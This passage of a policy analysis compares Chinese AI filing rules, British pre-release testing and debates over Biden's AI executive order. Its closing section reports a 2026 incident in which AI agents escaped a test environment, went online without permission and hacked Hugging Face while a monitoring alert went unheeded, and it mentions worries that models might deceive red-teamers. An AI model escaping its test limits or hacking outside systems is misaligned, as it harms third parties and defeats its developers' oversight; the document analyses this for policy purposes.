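4. Officials review the documents and put questions to the model themselves, while the company waits.
5. If they are satisfied, the company gets a filing number, which it must show to users along with the model's name.

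A company that connects its app to another company's filed model only has to register with the local office. But one that fine-tunes a model, or runs a copy on its own servers, needs the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter China. This gives start-ups a reason to build on an established company's model, and American critics of licensing feared a similar effect.

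### Two thousand questions

The Interim Measures do not explain how to assess a model. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, a technical document from March 2024 set the standard for the assessment. A fuller national standard took effect in November 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks and the material a company should prepare to test for them.

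| Material | Minimum size | What it covers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | 17 risks concerning politics, public order and discrimination | Weekly |
| General test questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, health and other subjects | Monthly |

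The final group ensures that a company can't pass by making its model refuse anything political. Under the 2024 document, a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of the permitted ones.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The general test must have at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, which include copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of which concern politics, public order or discrimination. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

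At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This may be a sensible target for offensive or inaccurate text but would be a poor one for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt to get such help had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once.

Besides covering content, the standard requires companies to look for software vulnerabilities and hidden "backdoors" in their models. But none of its 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or escape from human control, the three dangers in the US order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The 2024 document urged companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, though it prescribed no test for any of these. The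 introduction to the 2025 standard omits this warning.

### Why filing works like a licence

The CAC had a legal reason to use the word "filing", which sounds like a reporting duty. China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules, a limit somewhat like the one Biden faced. In practice, the CAC got round this by treating an incomplete filing as a reason to keep a service off the market. This comes close to de facto licensing, in which firms wait for government approval even though no law requires it.

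Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but restricted access to a group of users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, the same day several competitors also launched with official clearance.

An applicant may even be worse off than under a formal licence. The 2003 law normally gives officials 20 working days to decide on a licence and requires them to explain a refusal, but companies can't count on those protections when they file. Filing in Beijing took an average of two months in early 2026, after officials had introduced individual guidance to speed it up, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

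Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple released its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but completed the Chinese filing only in July 2026. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* commented that Apple had fallen behind in China before it had started. Apple also needed a Chinese partner to supply a model, which may account for some of the delay.

Chinese authorities pursue services that skip filing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI policy in 2025, describes a national campaign whose first stage targeted unfiled models, and finds that local penalties mostly concerned content and filing. In the first phase of another campaign, in 2026, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products for various violations, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

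### What 1,245 filings show

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or features that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). The 1,245 total is not a count of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes.

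Officials cleared 133 services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. China has more than 700 million users of generative AI, according to the same article. These figures are good evidence that requiring approval before launch need not stifle an AI industry, but they are not conclusive, because nobody outside the government knows how many services officials rejected or how many companies gave up. Checking a chatbot's answers is much quicker than testing whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack, so an American licensing agency could not have counted on working at that pace.

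Clearance does not prove that a company meets every requirement either. CSET's translators question how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

The larger gap is that China's Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so research and internal use generally fall outside them. A developer could train the most capable model in the country and have its own engineers use it for a year without filing anything. On a plain reading, publishing a model's weights for download is not a service to the public either. Biden's order was wider on both points because it covered development itself.

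### From the white paper to Bletchley

The British government set out its approach in a white paper, or policy proposal, on 29 March 2023. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. This approach was close to what Google and IBM were asking for in Washington, and it left the same gap in the oversight of general-purpose models.

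Ministers tried to fill that gap with voluntary access to models. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models.

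In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. They agreed that new models should undergo risk assessments before and after deployment, and that governments should make sure outside evaluations take place. No company committed to submitting a particular model by a particular date, and there is no penalty for not submitting one.

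The statement also makes each government responsible for models developed "within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so this wording made the US government responsible for arranging most of the tests. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but was not part of the testing statement.

### Who let the testers in?

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, Google DeepMind had given the British institute access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules, a position that had some support in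 the Bletchley text.

It is less clear that the companies broke a promise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also reports that three of four developers had failed to give access, but it lists Microsoft instead of Meta among the companies that had made the commitment. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter questioned whether any commitment existed. One participant in that discussion gave what seems the fairest reading, that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit but no specific written pledge.

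The institute gave a more positive account. It described "real engagement" from the leading companies, and later that year the institute (called the AI Security Institute since February 2025) said it had carried out several tests before release. Outsiders could hardly tell which account was right, because companies keep unreleased models secret.

Even when companies granted access, it was limited. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers could usually only send prompts to a model through a programming interface. They could not inspect the training data, and the developer might change the model after the test. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, had no power to delay a release or attach conditions to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to grant that power and argued that evaluations were meaningless without it. That overstates the case, because a developer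 that learns of a flaw before release can fix it. But the argument is right about developers that refuse to cooperate, because the AI Safety Institute could not test their models at all.

The institute's main strength was its staff. An undated recruitment page from the AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical employees and funding of £66 million a year. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. The two institutes jointly tested two leading models in late 2024.

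Cooperation had improved by 2026. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reached agreements with the institute and shared frontier models for evaluation before deployment. It does not list Meta or xAI, which both took part at Bletchley.

The agreements still have no statutory basis. Sunak's government spoke of "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier developers, and Labour promised binding rules for the same few companies before winning the July 2024 election. More than two years later, Britain still had no frontier AI bill.

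### The three systems compared

| | US order | Chinese filing | British testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Companies had to report but needed no permission | Companies must complete a filing to offer a public service | Companies choose whether to take part |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Before public launch, with in-house checks after major updates | Mostly shortly before or after release |
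| Object of scrutiny | Training runs, computing clusters, security, and the developer's own test results | Training data and the model's answers | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Publicity | Reports stayed confidential | The CAC lists filed services but not their test results | The institute publishes some results |
| State expertise | An export-control bureau, with technical help from NIST | An internet regulator experienced in controlling content | A specialist team of AI researchers |

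Chinese officials also relied on expertise from industry. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard, which sets the test that they and their competitors have to pass.

Suppose a hypothetical developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, uses the finished model internally for six months, and then sells it as a chatbot. Under the order, American officials would have heard about the run while it was still being planned. They would also have received the results of any red-teaming the developer did, but could not have run their own tests to check them. Chinese officials would have received no filing until the developer prepared its public launch, and would then have asked mainly what the chatbot said about politics and society. British testers might have found a hacking ability that the developer had missed, but only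 if the developer invited them to test the model, and probably near the end of the six months.

Only the US government had a legal right to learn about a frontier model before it was built, and about how its weights were protected. The Chinese government had a nearly complete register of the generative AI services offered to the public and the models behind them, which the other two governments lacked. The UK government had independent evidence of what the most capable models could do, which could not come from company reports or from tests of whether a chatbot's answers were acceptable.

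The US government came closest to combining two of these kinds of knowledge, because the Commerce Department received the compulsory reports and, from August 2024, its AI Safety Institute had voluntary access to some leading models.

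## Was the order an overreach?

The American reporting duty was lighter than the European or Chinese rules, but many American critics thought it went too far. On 21 March 2024 a House of Representatives subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", at which analysts from three free-market groups attacked the order. Some of their criticism concerned the duty to report on the largest models. Much of it concerned the rest of the order, which affected far more companies but mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Critics often treated the two complaints as one, although a person could object to the order's breadth and see little harm in the reports.

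### A defence law without an emergency

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. The administration answered that the threat to national security justified its use of the Defense Production Act.

Neil Chilson of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest case on Rounds's side. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the Act exists to speed up production in emergencies. He saw no shortage to fix, since the United States already led the world in AI, and he argued that an "ongoing" duty implied an endless emergency.

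The Act also applies outside emergencies, however. Mehra quotes its aim of meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", and the Commerce Department had long sent compulsory surveys to manufacturers in ordinary times. The lack of a crisis therefore does not settle the harder legal question of whether AI reports fell within the Act.

The critics had a better argument about who should make policy. Chilson noted that 78 AI bills were before Congress, and thought Biden should not decide by himself what legislators were still debating. Huddleston (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*, testified for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Congress rarely gets such power back and that a later president might use it for very different ends. Mehra's history of the Act gives this warning some support. She thinks both Trump and Biden went beyond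 what Congress intended, Trump when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020 and Biden when he used it to speed up baby formula production in 2022. Biden's use of the Act for AI was therefore less of a break with the past than his critics claimed, but it continued a trend they had good reason to dislike.

### Were reports a first step to licences?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". He had also warned of "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips", according to the R Street Institute's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government’s private sector regulation*. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, attacking licensing proposals and calling many AI "guardrails" disguised regulation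 that start-ups could not manage.

Biden's order required developers to hand over the results of tests. It did not require them to get permission for anything, and it never clearly required them to run tests. Some critics described the order as stricter than it was. Huddleston said that companies had to submit to red-teaming run by the government, and twenty state attorneys general wrote that the order required developers to carry out tests based on federal regulations.

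The complaint was more reasonable as a prediction. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani welcomed the order and were relieved to find no licensing or liability provisions, but in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* they accepted that the register of large training runs might be "a stepping stone" to either. Buchanan later said that his team had built institutions that could support stronger rules, which suggests that the critics had read the White House's intentions fairly well.

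Chilson explained how the voluntary guidance could in effect become binding too. The Federal Trade Commission punishes companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. After data breaches, it has also pointed to accepted good practice when deciding whether a company's security was poor enough to be unfair. Texas did later give NIST's guidance legal force, but by protecting companies that follow it.

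Turning the reporting requirement into a general licence would have required an act of Congress. Almost any mild rule could come before a stricter one, so the possibility of later licensing is a reason to watch the next step closely but a weak reason to withhold information from the government in the meantime.

### Counting arithmetic before anyone is hurt

Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest investors in technology start-ups, objected to the compute threshold itself. He asked what would happen if a model that cured cancer needed 10^26 operations, and he complained about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", as KSL reported. Thierer made the same objection more generally, arguing that officials should judge AI by its real-world results and leave alone the computing that goes into it.

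This approach suits a biased hiring tool, but the first bad result from a model that helps someone make a weapon might be a catastrophe. The order also set no limit on computing, and any test results a company sent would have been the kind of evidence Thierer wanted officials to use.

Horowitz also thought the threshold was too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with his worry about the cancer model, since a rule that nobody can enforce is unlikely to delay medical research. He could fairly reply that honest companies would still do the paperwork even if dishonest ones ignored it.

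### Social aims in a security measure

Some critics objected to the order's size. Chilson counted 136 products that it required from officials, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. He ranked it the third-longest executive order in American history, behind two presidential manuals for military courts. Cruz called it the longest, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The US Chamber of Commerce saw promise in the order but warned that short, overlapping deadlines would leave outsiders too little time to comment, according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*.

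Chilson also objected to the order's definition of AI, which is broad enough to include search engines, video game characters and perhaps financial software from the 1980s. Biden took the definition from a 2020 law on research spending, where its breadth did little harm. Under the order, dozens of agencies would use it to write guidance. The objection is sound for many of the order's instructions, but it doesn't apply to the reporting duty, which covered a far narrower class of models.

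Other critics objected to the order's politics. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a campaign group, opposed the order's plans to fight "algorithmic discrimination" and to involve the Federal Trade Commission in protecting competition. It feared that officials would treat unequal results as discrimination even if nobody intended them. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal the order, which it accused of hindering innovation and forcing left-wing ideas on AI developers.

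The drafters kept the order's social aims separate from its mandatory reporting requirements. Developers did not have to report on bias, jobs or misinformation as such, though one of the four interim red-teaming subjects, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, was loosely worded. The firmest safeguards against discrimination applied to the government's own use of AI, where Chilson said the order's legal and policy basis was strongest. Thierer called some other provisions reasonable and praised the steps on skilled immigration.

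Combining everything in one document was still a political mistake, or at least a gamble. Nine days after the signing, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that such a "muscular Democratic vision" could divide a Congress in which the parties still partly agreed about AI. The Republican platform confirmed this warning. A short order with only the reporting duty might have attracted much less hostility.

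### Did the paperwork favour large firms?

Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against burdensome rules that only the largest firms could satisfy, according to Maine's Press Herald. In the same article, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that mandatory reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

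An opinion article that the firm reprinted from The Wall Street Journal offers the more specific theory that large companies can support open models in public because they know the rules will begin to apply just when an open model becomes good enough to compete with them. This is a clever argument against any threshold near the frontier, but how much it matters depends on what happens to a company that crosses the threshold.

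Very little happened under Biden's order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected paperwork that, at $200 an hour, would have cost each of 15 companies less than $70,000 a year. That is about 0.05% of the price of renting the chips for one training run at the reporting threshold, so a start-up that could pay for the run could also have afforded the paperwork.

The big companies' position was confusing because they belonged to groups that disagreed about the order. NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* called it a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would stifle new competitors. Amazon, Google and Meta are members of NetChoice, a trade association, but Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) pointed out that they also belonged to groups that welcomed the order. SIIA, another trade association, whose members include Apple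 and Google, complained to FedScoop about the order's request that the Federal Trade Commission protect competition. That complaint is some evidence that the large firms had not captured the order.

### Secrets in government hands

Chilson objected that the Commerce Department could demand "highly confidential documents" from companies that might have no contract with the government. The law required officials to keep the information secret in nearly all circumstances, but spies could still steal it. Hackers based in China had broken into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email account a few months before Biden signed the order. BIS nonetheless proposed that companies send their first notices by email.

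A collection of reports from every leading developer would have been an attractive target for thieves, who could have learned what each company planned to train, where its computing clusters were and how it guarded its models. The weights would have stayed with the developers, so a leak from the government would not have released a model. Of all the complaints about the reporting duty, this one matters most in practice, but BIS could have addressed much of it with better security, without dropping the reports.

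### The test case of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models had the most to lose from licensing, and their supporters reacted first. The week Biden signed the order, Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter signed by the heads of the coding start-up Replit, the French AI company Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify, among others. The signatories saw the order as a threat to open software, which they believed kept the owners of closed systems in check. They weakened their case by claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was untrue.

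Narayanan and colleagues, who also favour open models, thought the order was good news on balance. Every open model then available was trained with well under 10^26 operations, so none would have triggered a report. They regarded licences and liability as the real dangers. A law that held developers liable for every misuse of their published weights would amount to a ban on publishing them.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at about the same time and had more than 1,800 signatories, including Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that closed models carry similar risks and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

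The statement does not mention the order, though it is sometimes counted among the attacks on it. Its signatories disagreed about how companies should release open models, and some of them approved of the order. One was Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office earlier in Biden's term and told FedScoop that she supported the order.

Biden had not settled the question of open models. In Section 4.6, he told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The task fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the department urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). NTIA received 332 comments in all and published its report on 30 July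 (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Recommendations* advised against restrictions for the time being. The evidence did not show that they were justified in 2024, or that they never would be. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people could already do without them. It also pointed out that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge that danger. In place of a ban, it proposed three steps:

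1. Officials would collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, and require audits of some advanced closed models where the law allowed it.
2. They would compare this evidence with warning levels chosen for each risk.
3. They would act if the added danger clearly outweighed the benefits.

The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model can find serious software flaws in January and the first open model can do so in October. Officials would have nine months to protect vulnerable systems or restrict the open model's release, after which it would be too late to restrict it. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. It also set aside the danger of AI escaping human control as speculative, because the AI agents of 2024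 could not yet do complex tasks by themselves.

Both sides could find support in the report. The investors had feared a ban, and after nine months of study Biden's officials recommended against one. A week before the report, Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model at the time. But NTIA listed compulsory licensing before release among the measures to keep in reserve, so the fear that study might lead to licensing had some basis.

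Open models still faced the threat of restrictions after the Trump administration revoked Biden's order. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and others published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The companies were responding to a report that some administration officials wanted to limit the use of these models. By then, many of the most popular open models came from China.

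### How much did the order slow anyone down?

Cruz said in May 2025 that the order "would have crippled AI in America". In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), Casado and his colleague Anjney Midha discussed how executive orders had, in the introduction's words, "chilled innovation". The order was in force for almost 15 months, long enough for a serious burden to have some visible effect.

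There is hardly any evidence that the reporting duty burdened AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected it to cover at most 15. The duty included no waiting period, and no company appears to have said publicly that it delayed a training run. xAI probably did most of the training of Grok 3, the first known model above the reporting threshold, while the order was in force.

Mehra, who expected the duty to slow American firms down, concedes that figures for the cost of compliance are not readily available. Private investment in American AI companies rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford. Investment might have grown faster without the order, but these figures show that the order did not cripple the industry while it was in force.

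The effect of the order's other provisions is harder to measure. A small software firm might have paid lawyers to follow dozens of new guidance documents, or dropped a product because it expected stricter rules, and neither would show up in national totals. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these effects. Many of the agencies' projects were unfinished when Trump revoked the order, so companies never faced all the regulation that Chilson had predicted.

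## Was the order too weak to constrain frontier developers?

Free-market groups called the order an overreach, but other critics thought it left the leading AI developers almost as free as before. Many of these critics still welcomed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, collected responses in *Reactions to the Executive Order* and described the mood among people worried about AI as "cautious optimism". He thought the reporting duties were "very mild" and noted that the order did not mention liability or licensing.

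Some groups had asked for stricter regulation before they saw the order's text. On 25 October 2023, five days before the signing, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) backed "a tiered federal licensing regime" similar to the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. The two groups addressed their letter to members of Congress, who, unlike Biden, could create such a regime.

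### Tests of the company's own choosing

Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate in May for reviews modelled on drug approval, responded to the White House's fact sheet before the order came out. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, he wrote that companies apparently had to share only their internal test results and could then release the model, however bad the risks. He also asked what would happen if scientists foresaw a danger that the company had not tested properly.

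The full text supported his view, because at first the White House wanted results only from tests "that the company has conducted". Outside scientists had no part in choosing the tests or checking the results.

Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel who works as an AI analyst, added that sharing test results has little value if nobody can act on them. He also warned, in Federal News Network's *Red Teams, watermarks and GPUs*, that human testers cannot anticipate every risk and that a future system might learn to deceive them. These are fair worries about red-teaming, but they count against licensing too, because licensing officers would have relied on much the same tests.

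Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous vehicles, pointed out to Marcus that the order covered only foundation models. It might therefore not apply to the software in a driverless car, and a company could add other components to a foundation model and claim that the product was something else. That claim would not have worked at first, because the interim rule applied to "any model" above the compute threshold.

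### Secret reports, and none on ChatGPT

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, became more critical after he read the whole order. On the day of the signing he praised the announcement but wanted companies to disclose much more, including their sources of training data, handling of complaints and energy use. He suggested a body like the one that sets American accounting standards could oversee these disclosures. In an update to *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), he wrote that the order would have no effect on ChatGPT or its competitors, and that the big companies had "hit a home run in heading off any effective regulation".

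O'Reilly was right that the order covered no existing model, but he exaggerated how far they fell below the threshold. He wrote that only models with "orders of magnitude" more compute would qualify, but the estimate Henshall cites puts GPT-4 at a fifth of the threshold. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* argued more convincingly that the threshold was "unreasonably high" for a rule that only required companies to report to the government.

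The drafters are less to blame for the order's secrecy. Axios noted that companies did not have to reveal their training data or the size of their models, which many experts considered essential for anticipating harm. But because of the Defense Production Act's secrecy rule, Biden would have needed another law to make companies publish such information.

### Guidance that bound no one

Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that "we don't need more 'voluntary' frameworks for regulating AI" and called for clear, mandatory requirements. She sent her comments on the Friday before the signing, so she was not judging the finished text. They still apply to much of it, since developers could ignore NIST's guidance without penalty.

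Her criticism is weak when applied to tests for dangerous capabilities, because nobody yet knew what to require. It is much stronger for computer security, where engineers already had well-established practices but the order set no minimum standard.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, praised Biden for including labour and civil rights. She thought everything would depend on strong enforcement, as companies would try "to set a self-regulatory tone", according to the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, was more hopeful. He told Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* that rules for government purchases would "trickle down" to private customers because the government buys so much technology. That could have worked for ordinary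 business software, but was much less likely to work for a research model that a company never intended to sell.

### Policing, privacy and hiring

Civil society groups' complaint was less about future models than about how police forces, employers and border agencies were already using AI.

Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, saw a "gaping hole" in the order because it mainly called for reports on police use of AI instead of limiting it. The group also feared that agencies would do the bare minimum and leave the order "toothless". This fear was reasonable because Daniel Ho of Stanford had found that agencies verifiably carried out fewer than half the actions in earlier AI orders, according to Scientific American. Agencies did considerably better with Executive Order 14110.

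The ACLU objected that Biden had exempted national security systems, including those used in surveillance and immigration, and left them to a later memorandum. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order but said it did too little about discriminatory face recognition. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University told NPR that the order contained no specific mandate to enforce the law against discriminatory hiring software (Michigan Public, 2023).

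Biden largely left privacy to Congress and asked it to pass a data protection law. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* also called on legislators to act, including by banning some uses of biometric recognition. The order also did not change who pays when AI causes harm. A president has little power to rewrite liability law, most of which comes from the states.

Policing is the one subject on this list where Biden could clearly have done more by himself. He had no authority over city police departments, but he was in charge of the FBI and the border agencies and could have banned them from using a particular tool.

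### Could a tougher order have survived?

Biden's defenders replied first that he could not legislate in place of Congress. White House officials said the same, according to Michigan Public, and Public Citizen's *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI* accepted that the order could only begin a long process. This answers the demand for licences but doesn't explain why the order required companies to report so little. If the Defense Production Act let the Commerce Department ask for red-teaming results, it presumably also let the department ask which dangers a company had not tested for, or how it was using a model internally.

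A second reply was that officials had to learn about AI before they could regulate it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Scientific American that the order was "a big lead-in to regulation" rather than much of a regulation itself, because agencies would collect so much information. This was a sensible plan for 2023, when officials knew little about the leading models, but it relied on Congress to follow it with legislation. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, later defended the order's modesty on similar grounds. None of the officials who drafted it appears to have called it too weak since.

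The third reply was that a harsher order would not have lasted as long. In Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that broad new rules from the Federal Trade Commission could fail under the major questions doctrine. He was referring to the commission's plans for data security, but an AI licensing requirement imposed by the president would have faced the same objection, and a court might well have suspended it within months.

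The argument is much less persuasive about revocation. Trump cancelled the order within hours of taking office, so a stricter one could hardly have lost the White House's support sooner. Mildness may also have helped keep companies cooperative. Axios observed that the order depended largely on the goodwill of technology companies, and a company fighting the government in court might not have let the US AI Safety Institute examine its new models in 2024.

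### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 breach, in which AI agents escaped from a test, mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model" running with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment (the agents did things their developers had not intended) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

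All three companies' models did this damage during the kind of testing that the companies had promised the White House in July 2023.

Suppose the order had still been in force and the Commerce Department had adopted the quarterly timetable that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. The table compares that timetable with the dates given by Axios and by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

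| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What the company would have owed BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw agents going online without permission | Nothing until the next quarterly notice |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its height | Nothing |
| 15 July | OpenAI did not yet know of the breach | A notice of large training runs and computing clusters |
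| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible | No immediate alert |
| Mid-August | OpenAI was investigating | Answers to detailed questions, if BIS had sent them at once |

The duty may not even have covered the research model. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but does not appear to have published the training compute of either. GPT-5 probably fell below the order's threshold, so these two might have as well.

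If the duty did apply, officials would probably have learned from red-teaming results that OpenAI had models with strong hacking skills. That would have been useful but unsurprising, since Hugging Face itself wrote, in a post quoted by KQED, that the breach matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Officials needed a more specific warning, that agents were already ignoring the limits of their test environment. The order's security questions were about keeping intruders out, so they didn't address the danger of a model escaping.

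OpenAI had not connected the signs either. Forlini reports that on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. The order's reporting duty would almost certainly not have revealed this risk in time, because a company can't report a breach it doesn't know it has caused.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a different reporting duty, with reports due at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model shows one of a list of abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse designed it for a government-run project, but the last trigger would suit private companies too. If the list had included acting outside a test environment, OpenAI would have had to report in May, about six weeks before the attack. Officials could not have stopped the evaluation, but having to write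 the report might have made managers take the warning signs more seriously.

When the breach happened, California's SB 53 already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. A senior Cal OES official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A California Assembly analysis describes the catastrophic risks the law addresses as those causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far too high a bar for an early warning. Developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned agents leaving their tests.

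### Would a licence have prevented it?

Pre-release checks like those Altman and Marcus proposed would have made little difference, because OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack. They could even have led to more tests like OpenAI's, since a company seeking approval would have had to show what its model could do with reduced safeguards.

A licence to develop models would have had a better chance. The licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in July 2023 might have required a company to keep a register of safety incidents. An inspector who read it in June could have seen that agents had gone online without permission and ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests properly. But the inspector would have needed to visit at the right time and recognize the importance of an entry that OpenAI's own staff had not acted on. The agency would also have had to make secure testing a condition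 of the licence, and the 2023 proposals focused far more on preventing the theft of models than on preventing models from breaking into someone else's computers.

Much of that protection doesn't depend on licensing. Congress could have set a minimum standard for isolating dangerous tests and required companies to report any escape within a day or two, without making them wait for approval to train a model. Biden might have been able to request prompt incident reports on his own under the Defense Production Act, but he didn't do so in the order.

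## What survived the revocation of January 2025?

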